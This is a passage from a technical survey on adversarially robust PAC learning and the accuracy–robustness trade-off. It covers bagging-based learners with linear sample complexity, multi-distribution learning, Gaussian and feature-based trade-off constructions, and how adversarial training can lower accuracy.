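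More data would solve the problem on any one of these distributions, since RERM is perfect once it has seen all 2n points. Montasser and colleagues extended the failure to every sample size by combining one such class for each n, on separate sets of points, and making the classifiers in each class err on the points of all the others. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but for every sample size n there is a distribution on which proper learners fail.

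ERM works in ordinary learning because a class of finite VC dimension can produce only a limited number of error patterns on a training set, so a member that does well on enough training data is unlikely to have done so by luck. The class above produces few patterns of standard errors but a huge number of patterns of robust errors, one for each choice of n points out of 3n, so a perfect robust training score is weak evidence of low robust error.

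### A vote that succeeds

An improper learner can avoid this problem. Each flaw belongs to only one classifier, so for a given n, a majority vote of any three different classifiers in the class labels every point positive and has zero robust error on D.

Montasser and colleagues proved that votes can learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner works as follows:

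- It runs RERM on every subset of the training set of a certain size, proportional to v.
- It lists the points that the adversary can reach from the training examples. There may be infinitely many, but if two points have the same label and each RERM classifier treats them alike, it keeps only one of them.
- It combines the classifiers by boosting, an algorithm that repeatedly raises the weight of the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. For any weighting, some RERM classifier errs on less than a third of the weight, which is enough for boosting to produce a vote that is right at every listed point.
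- It keeps only about v* of the voters, which is enough to preserve the majority everywhere.

The resulting vote depends on only about v·v* training examples, because each of the v* voters comes from a subset of about v, and this limits how much the vote can overfit. Suppose a classifier can be rebuilt from k of the n training examples and makes no robust errors on all n. A classifier with high robust error would be unlikely to get the other n − k examples right, and there are at most nᵏ ways to choose the k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's robust error is therefore at most (k ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − k). Setting k to about v·v* gives a sample complexity of order v·v*/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

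This bound can be much larger than v/ε. The dual VC dimension v* can reach 2^(v+1) − 1, so for v = 10 the product v·v* can be as large as 20,470. Even for linear classifiers, where v* is about equal to v, an input dimension of 3,072 gives a product of about 9.4 million. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the dependence on v could be linear and suggested trying bagging.

### Bagging robust classifiers

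Bagging trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the training set and lets the results vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, applied it to RERM. For each voter, his algorithm picks a random length t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. In the realizable case, a majority vote over about v* + ln(1/δ) such classifiers reaches robust error ε with probability at least 1 − δ from

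n = O((v + ln(1/δ))/ε)

examples. The dual VC dimension now affects only the number of voters.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same bound by a different argument and also obtained the optimal agnostic bound. Both papers are recent preprints and may contain undiscovered errors, but their agreement supports the realizable bound. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof of its central step is short enough to go through here.

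Their method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset A of the training set to get a classifier h_A, and all 2ⁿ classifiers vote on each input. Drawing one of these subsets at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each example to decide whether to keep it.

One can measure the robust error of such a vote by leaving out one example at a time. Let q be the number of examples i on which the adversary can defeat the vote of the subsets of the other n − 1 examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q ≤ 60v for any training set that some member of the class fits without robust errors, however large n is. Because the examples are independent draws from D, the deleted one serves as a fresh test example, so the expected robust error of a vote built from n − 1 examples is at most 60v/n.

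For the proof, let z_i be a point in the perturbation set of example i that the vote without example i gets wrong, for each of the q examples. At least half of the subsets that omit example i produce a classifier that errs at z_i, since otherwise the vote would be right there. Half of all subsets omit example i, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs at z_i. Averaged over all subsets, h_A therefore errs at q/4 or more of the q points z_i.

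The average can reach q/4 only if at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a classifier that errs at q/5 or more of the fixed points. If g is the share of such subsets, the average is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5, which is at least q/4 only when g ≥ 1/16.

But very few subsets can produce a classifier that errs at many given points. If A contains example i, RERM makes h_A correct on that example's whole perturbation set, including z_i. So a classifier that errs at r given points must come from a subset that omits all r corresponding examples, and only a fraction 2^(−r) of subsets do. Since r ≥ q/5, each pattern of errors arises from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets.

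The VC dimension limits the number of patterns. When q is at least v, a class can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of errors on q fixed points, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Between them, these patterns have to account for at least 1/16 of the subsets, so

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails for large q. It fails from q = 57 when v = 1 and from q = 349 when v = 10, and for every v it fails once q is at least 60v. For v = 10, about 7,000 examples are therefore enough for an expected robust error of 5%.

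The argument does not use the size of the perturbation sets. Once the points z_i are fixed, it depends only on how the class behaves on q ordinary points, where its VC dimension is at most v. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ instead of on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri build votes from the first t examples for many values of t and take a majority over those votes.

### Why a vote is harder to attack

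The adversary chooses a point of U(x) after seeing the classifier, so it can defeat a single classifier that errs anywhere in U(x). To defeat a vote, it must find a point where at least half of the voters err. Suppose 100 classifiers each err at exactly one point of U(x), and these points are all different. Each classifier makes a robust error on this example, but at every point of U(x) at least 99 of the 100 vote correctly.

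Let w(z) be the probability that RERM, trained on n random examples, misclassifies the point z. Montasser proves that the probability of drawing an example whose perturbation set contains a point with w(z) ≥ 1/2 is at most of order v/n. The worst point for w depends on D and n but not on the particular training set, so the adversary effectively has to commit to a rule that sends each x to one altered point. Under such a fixed rule, the learner faces an ordinary classification problem with VC dimension at most v. The adversary has more freedom against a single RERM classifier, because the worst point can change with every training set, and the classifier's expected robust error may not fall at all as n grows.

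Majority voting can increase error. If three classifiers are tested on three equally likely examples, and a different pair of them errs on each example, then each classifier errs on two thirds of the examples but the vote errs on all of them. The robust error of a majority vote is at most twice the average robust error of its members, because at least half of them err wherever the vote does.

Randomized classifiers use the same idea, drawing one voter at random for each test input and returning that voter's label. If the adversary must choose the altered input before the draw, its chance of success is the largest share of voters that err at any single point of U(x). If it sees the draw first, it faces a single classifier and the randomness doesn't help.

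In an earlier example, an input had label 1, one classifier erred only at the altered point u, and another erred only at the altered point w. Picking one of them at random lowers the expected robust error from 1 to 1/2, because only one errs at whichever point the adversary picks. A vote that returns 1 when at least half of the classifiers do has robust error 0.

With two labels, some deterministic vote is always at least as robust as the random draw. The proof uses the kind of averaging step that Hanneke and Shaeiri use in their agnostic proof. Let b(z) be the share of voters that label z as 1, and suppose the vote labels z as 1 when b(z) ≥ t and as 0 otherwise. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, the adversary defeats this vote on an example x with label 0 exactly when t is at most the largest value of b(z) over z in U(x). This happens with probability equal to the largest share of voters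 that err at a single point in U(x), which is also the adversary's chance of defeating the random draw. The same holds for label 1. Averaged over t, the vote is therefore exactly as robust as the random draw, so at least one fixed t does at least as well. The resulting classifier may lie outside the class.

### Noisy labels

In the agnostic case, RERM may err on the examples it trains on, so the counting argument no longer applies directly. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the errors on kept and omitted examples. Let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any member of the class makes on the full training set. For each example i, let z_i be a point in its perturbation set where the largest share of the voters trained without i err, and let p_i be that share.

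Now choose a random subset A by tossing a coin for each example. RERM makes no more robust errors on the kept examples than the best member for the full training set does, which is r/2 on average. At the points z_i of the omitted examples, it makes half the sum of the p_i errors on average. The omitted errors minus the kept errors form a sum with random signs, the same kind of sum that defines Rademacher complexity. With the points fixed and VC dimension v, its average is at most of order √(vn). Rearranging gives

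p₁ + … + p_n ≤ r + C√(vn)

for some constant C. Dividing by n shows that the randomized classifier's average leave-one-out error exceeds the best robust error on the training set by at most the order of √(v/n). An excess of ε thus requires on the order of v/ε² examples, as in ordinary agnostic learning.

The full learner sets aside about a third of the training data and uses it to choose the threshold t. If R* is the lowest robust error in H, the learner's robust error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

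R* + C(√(R*(v + ln(1/δ))/n) + (v + ln(1/δ))/n),

with a different constant C. This bound is tighter when R* is small. For v + ln(1/δ) = 100 and n = 10,000, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.02 if R* is 1%, compared with 0.11 if R* is close to 1. Montasser's agnostic bound is slightly weaker, with an extra factor of ln² n multiplying v inside a square root.

### The cost in training runs

Exact binomial bagging runs RERM 2ⁿ times, which is feasible only for the smallest training sets. In practice, random subsets are enough, because about v* voters reproduce the vote shares at every point to within a constant. For n = 1,000 and v = 10, bagging on random subsets takes at most a few thousand runs, ignoring constants, while the 2019 learner needed on the order of n^v, or about 10³⁰.

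Some classes need about v* runs of RERM. For every v, Montasser constructs classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 that a learner can access only by running RERM. If the learner runs it at most v* − 1 times, then on some realizable distribution its robust error is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many training examples it has. For v = 10, 2,046 runs are too few. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote over three independent ERM classifiers achieves the optimal rate.

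His proof hides from the learner which of two points has a positive true label and which has a negative one. It splits the classifiers that RERM has returned into two halves. The class is so rich that the input space contains two such points that one half labels both negative and the other half labels both positive. The true classifier tells the points apart, but RERM is very unlikely to have returned it. The adversary can move a fresh positive example to the positive point and a fresh negative example to the negative point, so the learner errs about half the time. A learner with a full description of the class could work out which point is which, so the limit applies only to learners that access the class solely through RERM.

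For a neural network, each run of RERM corresponds to a complete run of adversarial training. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve their robustness on new data or reduce robust overfitting, in which further training lowers that robustness.

For some classes, the learner can return a member of the class instead of a majority vote that lies outside it. On the line, the majority vote over an odd number of thresholds is the middle threshold, so a proper learner can return it. Hanneke and Shaeiri generalize this using the projection number K, the smallest integer K ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of members of the class, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/K of the collection dissents. Thresholds have K = 2. When K is finite, a proper learner reaches robust error ε with on the order of (K v ln K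 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

Finite perturbation sets also help proper learners. If each set contains at most M points, RERM needs about v ln M/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser attributes this bound to Attias and colleagues (2022). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at ρ = 8/255 each can take at most 17 whole-number levels, so ln M is at most 3,072 × ln 17, or about 8,700. RERM therefore has a guarantee for digital images, but it may require thousands of times as many examples as the guarantee for bagging. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners cannot always avoid a factor of ln M.

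### One example, a hundred or ten thousand

These results are compatible with the Gaussian theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, despite an apparent conflict. Linear classifiers in d = 10,000 dimensions, which have v = 10,000, illustrate how both can be true.

| Task for d = 10,000 | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Gaussian data, standard error of 1% | 1 is enough |
| Gaussian data, robust error of 1% at ρ = 1/8 | 100 are enough |
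| Hardest distribution, low standard error | order of 10,000 |
| Hardest distribution and perturbation sets, low robust error | order of 10,000 |

The Gaussian rows use the guarantees from the previous section with noise σ at most d^(1/4)/32. The 100 is an upper bound, equal to √d here. The lower bound is too weak to prove a gap at this dimension, so the figures only illustrate how the requirements grow with d.

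Ordinary learning can need 10,000 examples. Suppose D is uniform on 10,000 points that linear classifiers can label in every possible way, and a coin toss fixes each point's label. Some linear classifier labels all the points correctly, but the label of one point gives no information about the others. After 10,000 draws, about 37% of the points have not appeared, and any learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its expected standard error is still about 18%.

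A PAC guarantee must already allow for distributions like this one. On the Gaussian data, the adversary can raise the sample requirement from 1 to the order of 100, which is still far below 10,000, so the maximum over all distributions need not rise. The Gaussian theorem compares robust and ordinary learning on the same easy data, whereas the PAC theorems compare the hardest case for each, which may occur on different distributions.

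The PAC result means that doubling v roughly doubles the worst-case data requirement, with or without an adversary. Adding functions to obtain a robust classifier requires as much extra data as the textbook account predicts, and the attack adds at most a constant factor. The result applies to a learner that can use bagging, but not to a single adversarially trained network. A large gap is still possible on a particular dataset.

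An adversary sometimes makes learning easier. Montasser and colleagues take the class of all functions on an infinite input space, which has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable, and let the adversary turn any input into any other. Only constant classifiers can then have zero robust error, so the learner competes only with them. In the realizable case every example must have the same label, and the learner needs only one example to find it.

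The sample complexity for a particular class and choice of perturbation sets can therefore be far below v/ε. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues defined a complexity measure for each pair of class and perturbation sets that characterizes whether robust learning is possible. Montasser's new theorem implies that this measure is at most of order v, which confirms one of their conjectures. They also conjectured that a different dimension exactly characterizes the sample complexity for each pair, but that conjecture is still open.

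### An adversary with k distributions

So far the learner has seen examples only from D. In multi-distribution learning, the adversary picks one of k distributions D₁, …, D_k, and the learner can sample from each before returning a classifier. The classifier's worst-case error, meaning its highest error over the k distributions, must be within ε of the lowest worst-case error in the class.

These samples remove one obstacle in the 2016 "no free lunch" setting, because draws from D′ can reveal the labels of points that D never produces. Conflicting labels remain a problem. In the earlier two-point example where the label of a differs between D and D′, any single classifier has error of at least 0.7 on D or D′. Assigning a's label at random, with probability 0.5625 for label 1, lowers the worst expected error to about 0.39, and more data cannot lower it further.

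The simplest approach is to draw the same number of examples from every distribution, enough to learn each one separately. This takes on the order of kv/ε² examples. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) describes the corresponding number of examples for finite classes and asks whether (v + k)/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors, which would match a lower bound from Haghtalab and colleagues (2022). For v = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.05, kv/ε² is 40 million and (v + k)/ε² is 440,000.

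A sum of v and k is plausible because testing a classifier takes fewer examples than learning one. Estimating the error of one fixed classifier on one distribution to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, whatever the VC dimension, so testing it on all k distributions takes about k/ε². If the learner can use these tests to decide where to sample next, it may need the v/ε² examples for learning only about once. This is difficult because the classifier changes after each round of tests.

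Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, set out the gap as it stood in July 2023. The lower bound was of order (v + k ln k)/ε². The best upper bound was of order

(v + k) ln k/ε² + min{vk/ε, v ln k/ε⁴},

or about 4 million in the example, ignoring constants. In December of that year, *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gave an algorithm that needs on the order of (v + k)/ε² examples, up to logarithms and a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of k/ε. Up to these factors, serving k distributions costs no more than serving one as long as k is not much larger than v.

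This setting can also describe attacks on individual inputs. Suppose the adversary has k fixed distortions, such as a blur or a rotation, and must apply the same one to every input. Each distortion turns D into one of the k distributions, and a learner that knows the distortions can sample from all of them by distorting its own examples. If the adversary can choose a different distortion for each input, the problem becomes robust learning with k points in each perturbation set. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound of order v/ε² then applies, with no dependence on k. But the learner's benchmark becomes weaker, because the lowest robust error in the class is at least as high as the lowest worst-case error over the k distortions.

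## Does the trade-off remain when data are unlimited?

Suppose a learner knows the data distribution D exactly and may return any function as its classifier. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness then cannot come from a small sample, which *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) emphasizes, or from a restriction to simple classifiers, such as Nakkiran's linear class. A trade-off remains only if no single function has both the lowest possible standard error and the lowest possible robust error.

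### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a distribution for which the trade-off remains with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p₁ and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normal with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. The adversary may change every feature by up to ρ, where ρ is at least 2η but less than 1.

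When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. With ρ = 0.06, the adversary can lower every weak feature of a positive example by 0.06. The average then centres on −0.03, and its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is right with probability p₁ even under attack, because a change smaller than 1 cannot flip its sign.

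No combination of the features avoids the problem. The attack gives the weak features of a positive example exactly the distribution they have for a negative one, and vice versa. On some inputs, the strong feature indicates one label and the weak features have the distribution of the other. Such inputs occur with probability 1 − p₁ without an attack, when the weak features indicate the correct label, and with probability p₁ under attack, when the strong feature does. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart because the inputs look the same.

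Let s be the probability that the classifier sides with the strong feature on these inputs. Let a be the probability that it contradicts both kinds of feature when they agree. Then

standard error = (1 − p₁)s + p₁a,

accuracy under this attack = p₁s + (1 − p₁)a.

Since p₁ is at least 1/2, the second expression is at most p₁/(1 − p₁) times the first. A classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most

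p₁δ/(1 − p₁).

For p₁ = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where δ is the standard error rate. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the cap is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature. The derivation covers every function, so neither a richer hypothesis class nor more data can raise this cap.

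Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed a linear support vector machine that minimizes its expected loss on this distribution. For η ≥ 4/√d and p₁ ≤ 0.975, ordinary training gives standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, and both accuracies equal p₁.

The attack produces a single D′, and Theorem 2 of Papernot and colleagues fails here too. One function is nearly perfect on D and another is nearly perfect on D′, but every function's errors on D and D′ sum to at least 2(1 − p₁), which is 0.1 here.

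The condition ρ ≥ 2η is essential. When d = 10,000, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.15, a classifier can add 0.075 times the sign of the strong feature to the average of the weak features and predict the sign of the sum. A direct calculation gives standard accuracy of 99.97% and robust accuracy of 94.4%, close to the 95% that no classifier can exceed at this radius. If ρ rises to 0.2, any classifier with the same standard accuracy has robust accuracy of at most 0.6%.

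### The decomposition behind TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity

rob(h) = err(h) + boundary error of h.

The robust error of h is its standard error plus its boundary error, which is the probability that h labels a fresh example correctly but errs somewhere in that example's perturbation set. This identity is an exact form of the bound that made unlabelled data useful. It does not imply that lowering one term raises the other, and both are zero when the robust error is zero.

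Their evidence for a trade-off comes from a separate example, in which inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between adjacent bands of width ρ. The true labelling has standard error 0 but robust error 1, because the adversary can push every input into a neighbouring band. A constant classifier has standard and robust errors of 1/2, and no classifier has lower robust error.

This trade-off depends on the width of the bands. Suppose they are 0.2 wide and ρ = 0.01. The true labelling then makes robust errors only within 0.01 of the four boundaries, for a total of 8%. No classifier can do better. Each input up to 0.02 to the left of a boundary has a counterpart 0.02 to its right, with a different label. The adversary can move both to their midpoint, where any classifier errs on one of them. These pairs force a robust error of at least 2% at each boundary, or 8% in total.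 The true labelling is therefore both the most accurate and the most robust classifier, although the classes touch. The same argument works whenever the bands are at least 4ρ wide.

Zhang and colleagues used the decomposition to design a training method, TRADES. A network computes a score f(x) whose sign is the predicted label. Because 0–1 losses are hard to minimize, TRADES replaces them with a surrogate φ, a smoother function that is large when its argument is negative. It minimizes the average of

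φ(f(x)y) + max over x′ in U(x) of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ).

The first term penalizes wrong labels. The second penalizes changes of prediction within the perturbation set. It is an upper bound on the boundary error because, if the decision boundary crosses U(x), f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative for some x′ in U(x), and φ is at least 1 at such values. The designer chooses λ, and a smaller value gives robustness more weight.

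They prove that this approach gives an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error. They call the bound tight because, for any size of this excess, some distribution, score function and λ make the bound nearly equal to it. The bound may still be loose on a given dataset, and it does not show that the dataset has a trade-off. The method won a 2018 competition on adversarial vision with about 2,000 submissions.

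### Exact results for Gaussian data

For two Gaussian classes, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the most robust classifier exactly. A share π of the examples is positive. Inputs with label y have mean yμ and standard deviation 1 in every direction. The adversary can move an input a Euclidean distance of up to ρ, which is less than m, the length of μ. Let z be an input's position along the direction of μ. The most accurate classifier predicts +1 when

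z > ln((1 − π)/π) / (2m),

and the most robust one has m − ρ in place of m.

The proof first shows that for any classifier, there is a linear one whose standard and robust errors are no higher. The adversary in effect extends the classifier's error region by ρ in every direction, and among regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability from this extension. Against a linear classifier, the best attack moves every example straight towards the boundary, which has the same effect as reducing m to m − ρ. The usual formula for the best threshold then applies.

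When the classes are balanced, the logarithm is zero, so both thresholds are 0 and the same classifier minimizes both standard and robust error. There is no trade-off, although the attack still increases the error. With m = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this classifier has a standard error of 15.9% and a robust error of 30.9%.

When one class is rarer, the thresholds differ. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with π = 0.2 and the same m and ρ. The formulas then give the following errors.

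| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, threshold 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Most robust, threshold 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always negative | 20% | 20% |

The attack makes z weaker evidence, so the most robust classifier requires a higher z to predict the rare class. Without an attack, it correctly classifies only 35% of rare-class examples, compared with 62% for the most accurate classifier. Thresholds between 0.69 and 1.39 give the best possible trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, and even a deep network cannot improve on them. With three classes arranged in a row, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle one.

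For fixed Gaussian classes, the most accurate classifier's standard error is highest when the classes are balanced. But *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proves that the most robust classifier's standard error can rise as the classes become unbalanced. In one dimension, this happens when ρ exceeds m/2. With m = 1 and ρ = 0.8, both classifiers have a standard error of 15.9% on balanced classes. If only 30% of the examples are positive, the most accurate classifier's standard error falls to 13.9%, while the most robust classifier's rises to 26.1%.

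Balanced Gaussian classes can also have a trade-off if the adversary can change each coordinate by up to ρ. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show that the adversary can remove all class information from any coordinate whose mean is at most ρ in absolute value. Suppose one coordinate has mean 2y and 100 others have mean 0.2y, all independent with standard deviation 1, and let ρ = 0.2. The most accurate classifier uses all the coordinates and has a standard error of 0.2% and a robust error of 10.2%. The most robust classifier ignores the 100 weaker coordinates and has a standard error of 2.3% and a robust error of 3.6%.

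For independent coordinates and balanced classes, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that this trade-off disappears only if all the non-zero means have the same size and that size is at least ρ. They consider this implausible in practice. But they prove that the loss of standard accuracy is at most of order ρ² when ρ is small. In the example, halving ρ to 0.1 lowers the most robust classifier's standard error from 2.3% to 0.35%, close to the optimum of 0.2%.

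### Predictors that have to be sharp

*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) gives a more general result. In regression, where the predictor returns a number, if a small change to the input moves the prediction a long way, the two predictions cannot both be close to the correct value. With half the squared error as the loss, Bahmani proves that the standard and robust losses add up to at least one sixth of the mean squared change in the prediction that an adversary can cause. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy if every nearly optimal predictor is sharp, meaning that small changes to the input move its output far.

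In one linear regression example, the correct value is a weighted sum of independent standard normal coordinates plus noise of standard deviation 1, and the weight vector has length 10. An adversary who moves the input by 0.5 can change the best predictor's output by 5, which raises its mean squared error from 1 to 34.0. Shrinking all the predictor's weights by 10% lowers the error under attack to 32.4 but doubles the error without an attack to 2.

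The classification version adds little to the decomposition of Zhang and colleagues. It shows that the sum of standard and robust error is at least the probability that the prediction changes within the perturbation set. But robust error alone is at least that large, because when the prediction changes, at least one of the predictions must be wrong.

Bahmani also concludes that, when an adversary can change each coordinate separately, the radius that regression can tolerate shrinks like 1/√d. The calculation behind this has an error, because it uses the smallest value of a ratio where the definition calls for the largest. The conclusion holds if all the weights are equal, since many small changes then add up, but if the correct value depends on a single coordinate, the tolerable radius does not depend on d.

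### Classes that lie far apart

There is no trade-off if inputs with different labels are always more than 2ρ apart, as in the setting of Li and colleagues. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class then has zero standard error and zero robust error. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues fails this condition because its classes overlap, and the bands of Zhang and colleagues fail it because they touch.

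Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images satisfy this condition. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances they found. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad categories.

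| Collection | Usual radius ρ | Distance needed, 2ρ | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ρ, but only after Yang and colleagues removed a few training images. SVHN contained one image twice, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other, and another image with a wrong label. Restricted ImageNet contained three such duplicates and two very noisy images.

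Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary networks can represent a suitable classifier, by training them on the test images. Standard and robust accuracy on those images reached at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. This shows that the networks are flexible enough to fit these images robustly, but not how well they would classify new ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent and attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods.

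### The lowest possible robust error

Optimal transport is a more precise measure than the smallest distance because it accounts for how many examples lie too close together. If a positive and a negative example are at most 2ρ apart, the adversary can move both to the same point, and any classifier errs on at least one. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, when the two classes are equally common, the lowest robust error of any classifier is exactly half the largest share of each class that the adversary can pair off this way. If it can pair 200 of 2,000 positives with 200 of 2,000 negatives, the lowest robust error is 200/4,000, or 5%.

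They computed this minimum robust error for two categories at a time, using 2,000 training images of each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They focused on Euclidean distance because the categories were so well separated when the adversary could change each pixel separately that the bounds were uninformative. Adversarially trained networks had higher robust error than the computed minimum, and the gap grew with the radius. Training no longer converged beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the theory with explicit bounds that use the geometry of high-dimensional data.

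Yang and colleagues cite these calculations and similar ones by Pydi and Jog as further support, since the lowest robust error comes out as zero at the usual radii. But these values are for the sampled images, and on average they underestimate the lowest robust error for the whole distribution, because the calculation picks the best classifier for each sample separately, whereas a real classifier has to work on all samples.

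### From a separated sample to a separated distribution

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the distribution. They argue that close pairs of inputs with different labels must at least be rare, since none appear between the test and training sets. They infer that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the distribution by assuming that the sample represents all inputs that can occur.

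In high dimensions, the argument depends mostly on this assumption. Suppose 50,000 images of pure noise each have 3,072 independent pixel values between 0 and 1, and their labels come from coin tosses. Every pair of images will almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one pixel value. This sample is better separated than any in the table, yet no classifier can label new images better than by guessing. Yang and colleagues compared the real labels with random ones and found that the real classes were further apart. This is evidence that the labels follow a pattern, but it does not show that the distribution is separated by 2ρ.

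The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues provides a harder test, because its trade-off is proven. In a sample of 50,000 examples with d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and ρ = 0.06, two examples with different labels almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some weak feature, purely because of the noise. The required distance is 0.12, so the sample passes the separation test by a factor of more than 30. The optimal-transport calculation on this sample would give a lowest robust error of zero, but the true value for p₁ = 0.95 is 5%. Neither measurement can therefore rule out this kind of trade-off in images.

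### When each side is right

A classifier's standard error never exceeds its robust error, so the most robust classifier has a standard error of at most R*, the lowest possible robust error. Its standard accuracy is therefore at most R* below the best possible. If R* is zero, as it is for separated classes, there is no trade-off. The loss of standard accuracy is close to R* in the strong-and-weak-features example, where R* is 5%, and equal to R* in the narrow-bands example, where R* is 50%.

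Yang and colleagues' conclusion holds under a weaker condition than separation. It is enough that no permitted perturbation changes which label is most likely under D. The most accurate classifier then gives the same prediction throughout each input's perturbation set, so its robust error equals its standard error, and no classifier can have a lower robust error. This is true even when labels are noisy.

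A trade-off therefore requires an adversary who can change which label is most likely. In the strong-and-weak-features example, a positive input after the attack looks almost exactly like an ordinary negative whose strong feature is wrong. If robust error compared each prediction with the most likely label at the altered input, the accurate classifier would be counted as correct. An adversary's ability to change the most likely label is not sufficient for a trade-off, since such changes also occur with balanced Gaussian classes and wide bands, where there is no trade-off.

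For photographs, the answer depends on R*, which nobody has measured for their distribution. On CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. If the most robust classifier had to lose that much accuracy, R* would be at least 12.6%. Testing people could give an upper limit on R*. If someone labelled 95% of the images correctly under every permitted change, R* would be at most 5%, and most of the observed loss would have to come from something other than the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. That explanation would be consistent with a real but small trade-off.

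## Why can robust training lower accuracy when data are limited?

Even when a hypothesis class contains a classifier that is both accurate and robust on D, robust training may return one that is less accurate than ordinary training would find. With only n examples, many classifiers in the class can fit the data, and robust training changes which one the learner chooses. Schmidt and colleagues studied how much data a learner needs for low robust error, while this section covers how robust training affects standard error.

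In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) compare a standard network with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on test images from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. On the training images, both networks had 100% standard accuracy, and the adversarially trained one also had 100% robust accuracy. The hypothesis class was therefore rich enough to fit the training set robustly, and the drop in standard accuracy appeared only on new images. The drop could still have come from the difficulty of optimizing a network under attack. To rule this out, they built a problem with a convex training objective, for which an algorithm can find the exact minimum.

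### A staircase and a straight line

The inputs in this problem are numbers. Nearly always x is one of the integers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and occasionally it lies a distance ρ to the left or right of one. The correct output is the nearest integer, so its graph is a staircase with a flat step around each integer. The adversary may move x among the three points on the same step. Since the correct output doesn't change along a step, the staircase has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error. (Errors in this problem are squared differences between the prediction and the output.)

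The learner chooses from cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. This class is rich enough to include a curve that passes through every step of the staircase. Ordinary training minimizes the squared error on the training set plus a penalty on curvature. Robust training replaces each example's squared error with the largest squared error in its perturbation set. With unlimited data, both methods return the staircase.

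In a small training set, almost every input is an integer, and at the integers the staircase matches the straight line f(x) = x. Ordinary training selects this line because it has no curvature, and the line is also correct at integers missing from the training set. Robust training requires the curve to be flat around every training input, so the curve has to bend.

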